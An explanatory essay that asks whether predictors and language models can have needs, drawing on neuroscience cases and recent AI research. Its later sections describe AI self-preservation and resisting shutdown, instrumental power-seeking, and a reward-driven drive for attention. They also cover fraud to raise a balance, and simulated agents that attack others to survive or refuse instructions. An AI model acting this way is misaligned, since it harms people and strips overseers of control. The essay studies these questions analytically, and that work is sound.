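Leptin also changed how the brain responded to pictures of food. *The Use of Functional MRI to Study Appetite Control in the CNS* describes two patients whose nucleus accumbens was more active the more they liked a picture. Before treatment, this happened whether or not they had eaten, but after treatment it happened only when they had fasted. Two patients are very few, and comparisons before and after treatment can't exclude other influences, such as closer medical attention, though attention alone is unlikely to explain a loss of 60 kg in people who had been hungry since infancy.

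### The boy who craved salt

In 1940 Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter described a boy of three and a half whose appetite for salt had apparently kept him alive. According to *Curt P. Richter*, by Schulkin, Rozin and Stellar, Johns Hopkins Hospital admitted him because he was showing signs of sexual development. The staff gave him the regular hospital diet, which was low in salt, and he died. The autopsy showed that his adrenal glands were diseased, so his body couldn't retain sodium. His parents then said that he had always loved very salty food and that "salt" had been one of his first words.

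The boy can't have known what his adrenal glands did, and the hospital staff knew far more about nutrition, but his appetite had been a better guide to what he needed. Richter had seen rats survive the removal of their adrenal glands by eating extra salt, and thought the boy was doing the same.

People in general, however, don't seem to develop an appetite for salt when they lack it. Leshem's *Salt need needs investigation* (2020) finds no reliable study in which salt-deficient people spontaneously wanted salt, and notes that people can die of a sodium shortage with salt at hand. The New Zealand Herald's *Salt Starvation* (1936) reports that the biochemist R. A. McCance and three students had sickness, cramp, palpitations and mental languor when they went without salt, but it mentions no craving.

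Leshem suggests another explanation for children with adrenal disease, who often prefer salt to their medicine. Salt may make them feel better quickly, so they learn to like it. That could also explain the craving of the patient in *Darkened skin, vomiting, and salt cravings in a teenager* (2016), who had been vomiting twice a day for three years, long enough to learn. The boy in Baltimore may have learned in the same way, since he had been ill for much of his short life. In that case, he inherited only the capacity to feel relief, just as a rat that avoids a food it associates with illness inherits only the dislike of being ill. The published cases are also a selected sample, because a child with the same disease who never craved salt would probably have died earlier, and nobody would have written about his appetite.

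### Emotions from an electrode

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease or epilepsy. A few patients have suddenly felt emotions unrelated to their situation. In *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation*, Bejjani, Damier and colleagues (1999) describe a woman of 65 with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. While testing her electrodes, they sent current through the lowest contact on the left. Within five seconds her face showed profound sadness. She cried, said she no longer wished to live, and wanted to hide in a corner. Less than 90 seconds after the current stopped, the despair was gone, and for the next few minutes she joked with the examiner and tugged at his tie.

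The doctors got the same result on two later days, once with and once without her medication. Pretending to switch the current on or off had no effect. The contact was in the substantia nigra, part of the midbrain, 2 mm below the place where stimulation relieved her stiffness. None of the other 19 patients they had treated reacted like this, perhaps because their electrodes were in slightly different places.

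*Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus* (Parvizi et al., 2022) reports that stimulation near the ventromedial hypothalamus made one patient feel profound shame, sadness and fear. In animals, stimulating this region produces attacks that researchers labelled "sham rage", but the patient felt no anger. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* cites both cases as evidence that the steering subsystem produces complex emotions.

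An older objection is that stimulation produces only the movements of an emotion. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, describes how Jules Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus of cats while they drank milk or licked their fur. The cats showed signs of emotion but largely kept drinking or licking, and Masserman compared the response to a muscle twitch. The human patients answer part of this objection because they could say what they felt.

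Even so, despair is not a need, and neither patient started seeking anything. The cases do show that a current in a very small area of the brain can change how a person values her whole life without her learning anything new about it. But the midbrain or hypothalamus may not have produced the emotion alone. During stimulation, the woman's brain scan also showed increased blood flow in the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, and the hypothalamic site in the other patient had rapid connections to many of the same regions.

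A larger study suggests that such effects depend on the exact site stimulated. *Mapping autonomic, mood and cognitive effects of hypothalamic region deep brain stimulation* covers 58 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. It reports 627 bodily and behavioural responses and traces different symptoms to separate clusters of sites.

### Children with almost no cortex

The patients without pain or breathlessness had lost a drive but kept their knowledge. Children with hydranencephaly seem to have kept their drives and lost knowledge instead. In this condition, most of the cerebral cortex is destroyed before birth, often by something like a stroke, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem usually survives, often with much of the hypothalamus.

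The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five of these children, aged ten months to five years, and their families, and published his account in 2007. The children smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and fussed, arched their backs and cried when they were not. They preferred familiar people and had favourite toys and tunes. Some acted to get what they liked, for example by kicking hanging trinkets to make a noise or pressing a switch to start a toy.

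If Merker is right, a child can want things and enjoy them with hardly any cortex, the part of the brain that does most of its learning about the world. This fits Byrnes's division of the brain well. But the children had also learned what the switch did, so they hadn't lost all ability to predict. Many children with the condition keep some cortex, though Merker thought it was unlikely to work normally. Parents may also see more intention in a smile than a stranger would, although Merker watched and filmed the children himself. The children depended on their carers for everything, so their preferences alone could not have kept them alive.

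### Can people transcend their needs?

Bach said that people follow their needs until they can "transcend them". Hunger strikers are the obvious example. They may still be hungry but have chosen a goal that outweighs the hunger, or the goal may change the need itself, so that they no longer want food. If the goal only outweighs the hunger, strikers should keep craving food and eat eagerly once they give up the goal.

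Bobby Sands died in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland in 1981 after 66 days without food, and kept a diary for the first 17. He wrote that he could ignore the food that was always in front of him, but that he wanted brown bread, butter, Dutch cheese and honey. He also wrote that the body fights back against the lack of food, and that the mind matters most in the end. It sounds much more as if his need for food was outweighed than as if it had changed.

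Many other people who stop eating completely say that their hunger fades after the first few days. This is probably because the body switches to burning fat, and not because their goals change their need for food, as the second explanation would suggest. Doctors who used long fasts to treat obesity around 1960 saw the same thing in patients with no cause to defend. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a drive always grows with the shortfall, since a striker's body needs food more urgently in the fifth week than in the first, yet the striker may feel less hungry.

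Hunger persists when people eat too little for months. In 1944 and 1945, Ancel Keys and his colleagues put 36 conscientious objectors on roughly half their normal food for 24 weeks. The men had volunteered to help famine victims. That goal kept them on the diet, with few exceptions, but it didn't make them want food any less. They thought and talked about food constantly, and some began collecting recipes. When they could eat freely again, many had huge meals and still felt hungry.

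The predictive account of the hunger striker also fits these reports. In this account, a social expectation temporarily outweighs the bodily ones but leaves them in place, so it is a version of the first explanation.

A goal can outweigh some needs more than others. People can refuse food until they die, but healthy people who hold their breath on dry land nearly always start breathing again before they lose consciousness.

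Celibacy is harder to judge, because nobody dies from a lack of sex and desire declines with age. Richard Sipe, a psychotherapist and former priest, estimated in 1990 that only about half of Catholic priests in the United States were practising celibacy at any one time. Many of the people he interviewed were his patients, so the figure is rough. Still, it suggests that a sincere vow often leaves the desire intact. Some celibate people report that their desire has faded, but without a comparison group of the same age, researchers cannot tell whether the vow was responsible.

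A hunger striker may also be serving one need at the expense of another. Sands refused food for a cause he shared with his fellow prisoners, and doing so could satisfy the social needs in Bach's MicroPsi. On that model, he transcended hunger but not his needs in general. Someone who had transcended all of them would have to pursue a goal that served none, and Bach's list is broad enough to cover almost any goal a person might die for.

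## The argument that a predictor trained only on data would lack needs

A hunger striker sets a goal against a need that was there first. When Bach called language models golems on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he implied that they have no such needs at all. He didn't set out his reasoning in full, but it seems to go roughly like this:

1. Training on recorded data rewards a predictor only for giving high probability to what the record contains.
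2. That reward doesn't depend on the predictor's own condition. It is the same whether the computer is cool or overheating, and whether or not anyone will ever run the program again.
3. Text records what needy creatures say and do, but not the bodily signals that made them do it.
4. So the predictor can represent needs without having any.

The second step matters most. The third step isn't quite true, since medical papers contain many blood sodium readings, and a developer could even train a predictor on recordings of every thirst neuron in a rat. The predictor would then forecast the rat's thirst very well, but only the rat would be short of water.

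A language model can easily write about bodily needs even though it has no body. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, and its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". The model had been through post-training, but a good predictor of human-written text would probably use the same words.

The first three steps show only that training gives a predictor no reason to have needs, so the argument leaves open whether a predictor could end up with some anyway.

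### A corpus of hungry people

Suppose that half the speakers in a corpus (a collection of texts) are hungry. Each time they speak, hungry people ask for food 80% of the time and the others 10% of the time. A predictor that has learned these frequencies and has no clue about a speaker will give a request for food a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. A mention of a rumbling stomach might raise this to 80%, and a mention of a large dinner might lower it to 10%. What the speaker has already said is a clue too:

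| What the text has shown so far | Chance that the speaker is hungry | Chance that the speaker asks for food next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 50% | 45% |
| A clear sign of hunger | 100% | 80% |
| A clear sign of having eaten | 0% | 10% |
| One earlier request for food | 89% | 72% |
| One earlier remark about something else | 18% | 23% |

(The last two rows assume that nobody eats between remarks.)

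Detecting hunger improves the predictor's score. Its average surprise is 0.99 bits per remark without clues and 0.60 bits with a clear clue every time. Training will therefore strengthen whatever parts of the network detect signs of hunger, and the predictor will represent hunger in the sense that these parts affect its predictions.

But the figures in the table don't depend on whether the predictor itself is short of anything, and they stay the same even if its computer's battery is almost empty. They also have no built-in direction, whereas hunger pushes a rat towards food whatever other rats do. Suppose the corpus came from a community in which hungry people were usually fasting, so that they asked for food 10% of the time and people who weren't hungry asked 80% of the time. The predictor would learn this pattern just as easily, and a mention of a rumbling stomach would then make it predict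 fewer requests for food.

### Facts without preferences

Byrnes supports the argument with Hume's law, the principle that facts about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his 2026 summary of changes to a series of essays, he writes that without the steering subsystem the cortex could only build a model of the world by predicting sensory input, which would give it an "is" but no "ought". He compares this with MuZero, a program that learns to play games through planning and reward, which would make random moves forever if a programmer fixed its reward at zero.

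In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) similarly argue that a system has to rank some of the things it perceives as better than others to pursue a goal. They argue that a purely predictive model learns which symbols go together, but that this doesn't rank the symbols as better or worse.

The comparison with MuZero has a weakness, however, because MuZero does nothing useful without a reward, while a language model that has only learned to predict can write a convincing letter asking for food. Developers turn the model's predictions into behaviour by *sampling*. A program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so a prediction of what a hungry person would write becomes an actual request.

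A language model's predictions become its behaviour when text is sampled from them. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says that nothing in biology works this way. A rat doesn't start eating just because it predicts that another rat will eat. So Hume's law, that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" alone, could be correct and still be little help in predicting how a language model will behave, because sampling produces behaviour without any "ought".

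Sampling can produce something that looks like a lasting need. If the text contains no clue about hunger, the first remark will be a request for food in 45% of runs. That request becomes part of the text and raises the chance that the next remark is also a request to 72%. In the other runs, the chance that the next remark is a request falls to 23%. Sampling has in effect picked a hungry or a well-fed speaker at random, and the program tends to continue with that speaker. Someone who saw a single run might conclude that the system was hungry. Over many runs, though, about half the speakers would be hungry, matching the proportion in the corpus whatever the state of the machine.

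### Predicting someone who wants something

One reply to the argument is that a system can't accurately predict creatures that have needs unless it has internal states that work like needs. Marks and colleagues describe a model that, before any post-training, continued a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David has secretly been after the same job for months. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what both of them want.

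In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to emotions, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. They found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and influence what the model writes. They presume that models also represent hunger and fatigue, though assistants rarely express these outside roleplay. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that models without post-training encode emotion as well as those with it, so prediction alone seems to be enough to create such representations.

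These states could have much in common with a drive. In the example of the hungry speakers, the predictor's hunger state makes requests for food more likely. If starving people in the corpus asked for food more often than slightly hungry ones, the state would have a stronger effect the hungrier the speaker was. The effect would also fade once the speaker in the text had eaten.

The state lacks a fixed owner, whereas a rat's thirst remains its own when another rat comes into view. Linda and David want incompatible things, and the model represents both wants, so it would be odd to treat both as the model's own. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion patterns follow whatever emotion matters at each point in the text. They didn't find lasting activity that represents the assistant's own emotional state, although the model can look back through the text to work out what that state was.

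So training on prediction may produce most of the mechanisms of a need without connecting them to a shortage. An engineer could connect them by writing a robot's battery level into the text the model reads, much as in Bach's thought experiment about GPT-3. The fact that the signal arrives as text would be a weak reason to call the need fake, since hunger also depends on a signal, as leptin deficiency shows. But the need would belong to the robot as a whole, and it would exist because the engineer had connected the model to the battery level.

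### Playing a character with needs

The same machinery can drive behaviour when a model plays a character. Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author, and the assistant it plays to one of the author's characters. They think it is risky to attribute goals to the model but reasonable to attribute them to the character, as readers do with characters in novels. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines such a character, or persona, as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. Inferring a speaker's persona makes their text easier to predict, so training encourages models to do it.

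A model playing a character who is afraid of being switched off will write what that character would write, and if it has access to email and computer code, it may also do what the character would do. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a model of human text isn't goal-directed as a predictor, but adds that sampling from it often produces goal-directed behaviour, because the people it imitates have goals. It hardly matters to anyone trying to switch such a system off whether it wants to survive or is only playing a character that does.

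The difference between a character's need and the system's own matters more for predicting what the system will do later. A character's fear may disappear when a new conversation begins or the text turns to someone else, and its hunger may end when the text says it has eaten. A need of the system's own should persist until something in the system changes.

A character played by a model may also get its motives from stories about different people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after further training on third-person stories about humans, a model's assistant took on traits of the stories' characters. This weakens the argument in practice, because training on text alone can change what an assistant appears to want. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that an assistant could end up with a mix of many people's values, including some its developers never intended.

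Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the characters account for everything a finished assistant does. On one view, the model is like the laws of physics in a simulation, and only the simulated people want anything. On the opposite view, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the assistant to achieve them. They say that people usually take the first view of models without post-training. That view also fits the argument, since pursuing a goal of its own doesn't improve a predictor's score.

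### What post-training changes

The argument doesn't apply directly to the leading chatbots of 2026 because they are not pure predictors. Post-training rewards their outputs for something other than matching a record, so the argument's first step doesn't hold for them.

Suppose that human raters like it when a chatbot asks for food, and that training on their ratings doubles the odds of a request. In the earlier example, with no clue about the speaker, the odds were 0.45 to 0.55. Doubling them gives 0.90 to 0.55, a probability of 62%. The model now produces requests more often than the corpus would justify.

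Fornasiere and colleagues would call this a preference. They define a goal-directed system as one that favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. By this definition, a program that learns to sort data into classes has no preference if its training counts every example equally, but it acquires one if a developer gives double weight to one class. Giving double weight to requests for food would also produce exactly 62%. The definition is clear but easy to meet, and few people would say that such a program needed food.

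The second step of the argument still partly holds after post-training. The reward depends on what raters like, or on whether code passes its tests, but still not on the model's own condition. Nothing in the model runs short and is then replenished. The result is more like a taste, or the kind of curiosity that has no set point, than a hunger.

In many models the rewards also stop when training ends, whereas an animal's steering subsystem keeps rewarding it for life. Byrnes expects this to matter a great deal for future AI that learns continually, as brains do. He compares such an AI to a child who grows up and moves to a distant city, where the parents' lessons may fade as the adult learns which habits are rewarding. The AI's behavior would likewise depend less on its early training than on its reward function and the world it encountered.

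Marks and colleagues saw the effect of post-training in a test where a coin toss decided which of two tasks the assistant would get. A model without post-training gave heads and tails about equal probability, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a higher probability to the result that would bring the assistant its preferred task. The coin toss was in the user's part of the text, so the preference affected predictions beyond the assistant's own lines.

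It is less clear how much of this preference post-training creates. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions of activity linked to character traits form early, while a model is still learning to predict text, and can still steer it after post-training. This suggests that post-training mostly strengthens or weakens existing traits. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that mastered chess and Go without human examples. If developers make post-training a larger share of training, it will probably add more new behaviour. Marks and colleagues expect this too, although they hadn't noticed their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

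They also describe how post-training could create a drive that belongs to no character. If developers reward a model for holding users' attention, it may learn to switch between characters until one works. None of the characters would have to care about attention, but the system would behave as though it did. In this thought experiment, the drive would come from the reward rather than from the text.

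### Goals that serve other goals

A system may also come to protect itself as a means to something else. A robot built to deliver parcels can't deliver them with a flat battery, so it has a reason to recharge even if nobody told it to. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) summarises a well-known argument that systems pursuing goals will nearly always try to preserve themselves and gain power, because both are useful for almost any goal. Byrnes thinks this applies mainly to systems whose goals concern the state of the world weeks or months ahead, since gathering resources takes time to produce benefits.

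A goal of this kind can look like a need, but it depends on the goal it serves. Once the robot has delivered its last parcel, it no longer has a reason to recharge, while a rat with nothing left to do still gets thirsty. The man who couldn't feel pain burned his fingers, which suggests that such a goal may also protect a system less reliably than a drive would. A machine might be more careful than he was, though, because it wouldn't necessarily get distracted.

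This reply assumes that the system already has a goal, and accurate prediction might seem to be a pure predictor's goal. Suppose that an AI publishes forecasts of whether a bank will fail, and that the bank's customers read them. If the forecast is 20%, most customers stay calm and the true chance is 20%. If it is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average surprise is 0.72 bits after the first and only 0.08 after the second. If developers kept whichever version of the AI had the smallest errors in use, they would favour the one that forecasts 99% and almost certainly ruins the bank. This is the dark room problem again, except that here the system makes the world more predictable by harming other people.

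Training only on a fixed record doesn't reward a predictor for causing a panic, because its forecasts can't change the record. Bengio and colleagues therefore require *consequence-invariant* training, in which the effects of publishing a prediction never influence which predictor the developers keep. If a forecast could affect the outcome, their system would estimate the outcome's probability under each forecast it might publish. Separate code would then use rules that people can inspect to choose among the self-consistent forecasts, meaning those that would still be accurate once published. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure these hypothetical estimates are accurate.

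The argument is therefore fairly strong for a system that learns only from a fixed record and answers questions about it. It is weaker when developers sample from the system, reward it or let its own results shape its training, and they do all of these to some extent with current models.

### Proposals to build needs in

If needs don't come with prediction, designers have to decide whether to add them. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does, and much less with language models. The programmers of such an AI would have to write its reward function, and they could write anything they liked.

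Byrnes doesn't think social motives would appear by themselves, because intelligence doesn't seem to require them. Some very capable people have little concern for others. A company that wanted an AI to make money would probably reward it for a rising bank balance, which might work well until the AI found a way to raise the balance through fraud. Byrnes concludes that such an AI would be indifferent to people unless someone figures out how human social drives work and builds an equivalent, which he says nobody knows how to do yet.

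To show that social drives have their own machinery, he points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, sociability and aggression. The isolation neurons in mice are a good example. But he is extrapolating from rodents when he suggests that the human desire for justice has a similar source.

Language models look like a counterexample, since they are often considerate even though nobody programmed a social drive into them. Byrnes answers that they imitate considerate people, and that an AI that learned mainly from rewards wouldn't get this benefit. If he is right, his warning should apply more strongly to language models as reinforcement learning shapes more of their behaviour.

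The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made a more radical proposal in 2019. They wanted to build robots from soft materials that can be damaged, with sensors throughout, and to have each robot keep its internal state within safe limits. They hoped such a machine would have something like feelings and care about what it did. Its success would depend on its own state, so the second step of the argument wouldn't apply to it. A robot that can fall apart also comes closer to meeting Nave's condition for having needs than software with a set point does, though she might still object that the robot doesn't rebuild itself as a bacterium does.

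Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, provide some support for this view. They call most current training passive, because people select the data and the system acts only late in training, if at all. In living things, by contrast, "needs and goals are present from the outset". The brain predicts what the body will need, judges events by whether they help, and meets those needs in ways that range from sweating to buying an umbrella. They think human care for others depends partly on the same bodily systems, and ask whether designers could add such care to a finished AI or would have to include it from the start.

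They say it is unclear whether passive training will ever reach a fundamental limit, and that passive and active learners may form similar representations of some things, such as space. Their case for bodily regulation is therefore stronger as an account of where animals get their values than as a prediction about what machines can't do.

Ma and Narayanan deny that an intelligent machine needs a body. They agree that motivation requires grounding, a consistent connection between symbols and something outside them, but they think a digital environment can provide it. They imagine a program that tries to earn money online by writing software, tracks which jobs pay best and asks a human helper to make bank transfers. For this program, money would be a measure of success grounded in the real world. In response to Damasio's emphasis on survival, they say that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting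 goal and that others could be equally demanding.

This argument is persuasive about intelligence but doesn't settle whether the program would have needs. The program's goals come from the human helper, and Ma and Narayanan say that a program could be intelligent even if it didn't care and only followed instructions. Man and Damasio could agree and still hold that a machine can't care unless it has something of its own at stake. But a machine with such a stake would have a reason to resist being switched off, even without any other goal.

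### Proposals to leave needs out

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid giving AI that reason. He told 80,000 Hours that a safe system should be built on an honest predictor that isn't trained by reinforcement learning. His organisation, LawZero, is developing such a system, called Scientist AI.

Bengio and his colleagues think that training ordinary language models to imitate human text plausibly leads them to imitate human drives, and that rewarding the models for answers people like makes this worse. They therefore want to change the data as well as the training. If Anna wrote in an email that she was hungry, their system would record as a fact that she wrote this, with the date and source. It would treat the claim that she was hungry as a separate statement and assign it a probability.

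In the corpus of hungry people, an ordinary predictor gives a 72% chance that a speaker who has asked for food once will ask again, and sampling from that prediction may lead the predictor itself to ask for food. The Scientist AI would instead estimate an 89% chance that the speaker is hungry. Because it would answer a question about her rather than continue speaking as her, her hunger would have no direct way to become the system's behaviour.

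Bengio and colleagues also consider whether a dangerous predictor could arise by accident. They argue that it would have to make many coordinated errors, for example by repeatedly underestimating the risks of steps in the same harmful plan, and that very few possible predictors would do so. Their main result is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors found among those with similar training scores, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured R or C for a real system. The argument depends on R and C being small, which is harder to establish than the inequality. R could be much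 larger than hoped if harmful errors had little effect on the training score.

LawZero says the case rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee. The argument doesn't cover people who misuse the predictor, or larger agents that use it as a component, which LawZero is also working on. Bengio and colleagues also don't provide a finished method for separating facts from claims in ordinary text. Still, an agent whose goals are in a separate program that people can read would be easier to check than one whose goals came from billions of pages of text.

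A system without drives would also lack curiosity. If two theories fit the past data equally well, the Scientist AI would average their predictions and wouldn't look for an experiment to decide between them. Fornasiere and colleagues regard this as a safety feature. But people or other programs would have to decide which experiments were worth doing.

Marks and colleagues suggest a more modest change: adding stories about admirable AI characters to the training data. These characters could be comfortable with being switched off or modified, a trait that is rare in stories about people. The assistant would still be a character with preferences, but it might not copy the human fear of death. This would be much easier to try than a new kind of predictor or a robot that can be hurt. But it would work only to the extent that the character controls what the system does, and it wouldn't remove a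 drive that came from the rewards in post-training.

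## Tests of motivation in language models

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models gave high ratings to explaining code and low ratings to counting from one to a billion, which one model called "repetitive and time-intensive".

There are at least four possible explanations for such a rating. People find counting dull, so a model that imitates human text would call it dull too. Post-training may have rewarded enthusiasm for certain kinds of work. The wording of the question may have suggested an answer. Or the model may have a lasting internal state that the task would improve or worsen, as a need requires. Several of these could be true at once, but researchers can use different controls to separate them:

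| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Test a base model, which has only learned to predict text | The base model behaves in much the same way |
| Post-training | Compare versions of one model saved at different stages of training | The behaviour appears or grows during post-training |
| Following the prompt | Remove or reword the part of the prompt that suggests the behaviour | The behaviour disappears or changes |
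| A persisting state | Change the internal state but keep the text identical | The behaviour changes, and stops when the state returns to normal |

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the most direct test of the claim that prediction alone doesn't produce needs. Few researchers have done it, partly because a base model often continues a question instead of answering it.

### Ratings, effort and choice

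Nahum and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small open models, all of them post-trained. The ratings weren't random. When a model rated the same task twice in separate sessions, the two ratings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.88). The models then did the tasks, and a language model graded the results:

| What the rating should predict | Correlation with rating before the task | Correlation with rating after the task |
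|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Effort, as the grader saw it | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Length of the answer | 0.18 | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.33 means the rating accounts for about 11% of the variation in quality. The later ratings probably did better because the model's input then included its finished answer.

Models also tended to choose tasks they had rated higher in a separate session. The researchers offered each model 1,500 pairs of tasks and told it to pick one from each pair and do it. When a model picked the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. The researchers stopped the model before it began the task, so the choice took hardly any work.

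The reports predicted behaviour modestly. This doesn't show that motivation caused the behaviour, because the task could affect both. For example, counting to a billion would take far more text than a chatbot can produce, so the chatbot will do it badly however motivated it is. Comparing tasks of equal difficulty would reduce this problem.

The researchers also tried to change the models' motivation by adding a sentence before the task. Promising $1,000 raised the ratings, but this kind of encouragement improved effort and quality only in some models. Discouragement worked more reliably. Models told that "there is no point in trying hard" gave lower ratings and shorter answers. That sentence is close to an instruction, so following the prompt explains the result well. The effect of the money is harder to explain that way, but the promise can't have relieved any shortage, since a chatbot has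 no use for $1,000. The models probably responded as people in their training text would.

To compare the models with people, the researchers asked 162 participants to judge 60 of the tasks. Some judged how motivated a typical person would be to do each task, and others judged how motivated an AI system would be. The models' ratings correlated with both the judgements about people (0.47) and those about AI systems (0.39), although the two sets of judgements didn't correlate with each other. For example, participants expected people to want to volunteer at an animal shelter and AI systems not to, but the models rated it highly. The models can't volunteer at a shelter, so this rating most likely came from what people write about shelters.

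The resemblance is to people's beliefs about human motivation, because the participants didn't do the tasks or rate their own motivation. Nahum and colleagues suggest that models learn the human pattern from text and pick up expectations about AI in post-training, but this remains a guess because they didn't test any base models.

### Pain and death in the prompt

Some experiments make a model choose between its task and its own supposed interests. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nine models had to win as many points as possible by picking 1, 2 or 3. The researchers wrote in the prompt that picking 3 would cause momentary pain, varied its stated intensity, and ran each prompt 50 times. When the prompt didn't mention pain or pleasure, all nine models picked 3, the highest-scoring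 option, every time, so they understood the game.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ accepted mild pain for the extra point from picking 3, but mostly gave up the point when the pain was strong enough. For GPT-4o, each step up the ten-point pain scale divided the odds of picking 3 by about five. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. In another version, where picking 2 brought pleasure instead, GPT-4o and Command R+ gave up points for enough pleasure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

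An animal accepts more discomfort for water as it gets thirstier, and biologists use such trade-offs as evidence of pain in animals. But the animal feels the shock or the cold, whereas for these models only a word in the prompt changed. Command R+ avoided weaker pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating", which looks more like a quirk of that word than a response to how bad the outcome was. Keeling and colleagues concluded only that some models may represent in detail how strongly such feelings motivate people, and they acknowledged that a model could do this by mimicry.

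In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models in charge of agents on a simulated grid. An agent used up energy at every step, gained 50 units whenever it found food and died if its energy ran out. It could also share energy with other agents or kill them and take theirs. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

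In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83% of trials. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch some treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied on both paths.

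Masumori and Ikegami then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, though Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. They interpreted GPT-4o's change as evidence that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. It seems at least as likely that GPT-4o was continuing a different kind of story in each version. The agents' energy was the same in both versions, so a drive that depended on energy should have been equally strong. But a person might also act differently after learning that a danger was only a game, so the result doesn't rule out a survival motive.

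There also seem to have been only six trials per condition, since all the percentages are multiples of one sixth. If so, chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-4o's about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami think that the models learned to value survival from human text. Repeating the experiment on a base model could test that, and rewording the prompt could test how much the result depends on how the situation is described. The new prompt could call energy "units" and say that an agent at zero leaves the grid, without mentioning death or killing. They tried "eliminate" in place of "kill" and got similar results, but that wording still describes a fight for survival.

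### Knowing when to stop

Many bodily needs have a set point, so an animal that has had enough should stop. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could do the same when a prompt told them to. Each model had to keep a number close to a target for 100 steps by choosing how much to consume, while random changes pushed the number up or down. It earned a point for each unit it consumed, but once the number was more than 10 away from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of the gap. It could see all its earlier moves and rewards.

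Both models mostly succeeded in ten runs each. When they had to control two independent numbers, they often started well and then let one of them run away. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to consume 15, 20, 25 and 30 units in successive steps, although the number was already about 300 above its target. It carried on like this with a few interruptions and was consuming 325 units at a time by step 99. According to the scoring rule, that last helping earned it 325 points and cost it almost 110,000. (Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples of such failures rather than an overall rate.)

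A rat with a working thirst drive wouldn't drink like this. One explanation that Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider is that the models were continuing a pattern, as a text predictor might easily continue the series 15, 20, 25. Another is that reinforcement learning taught the models that more reward is usually better. Hiding the earlier moves would help to decide between these explanations. The models didn't need to see those moves, so if the runaway consumption stopped, copying the pattern was probably the cause.

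Both models date from 2024, and current ones may handle two targets easily. Even perfect control wouldn't show that a model had a need, because the prompt supplies the target and the penalties. A model that kept some quantity steady without being asked would be stronger evidence.

The agents on Masumori and Ikegami's grid had no target. Once food was plentiful and they could no longer reproduce, GPT-4.1 mini's agents settled near the food, while GPT-4o's agents kept exploring. Settling resembles satiation, and exploring perhaps resembles curiosity, but every prompt stated how much energy the agent had, so the models could also have inferred that they didn't need to move.

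### Consistent preferences are not needs

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured what models prefer without giving them a task. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders and then looked for a set of values that would explain a model's choices. In their statistical model, the value of an outcome varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

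P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

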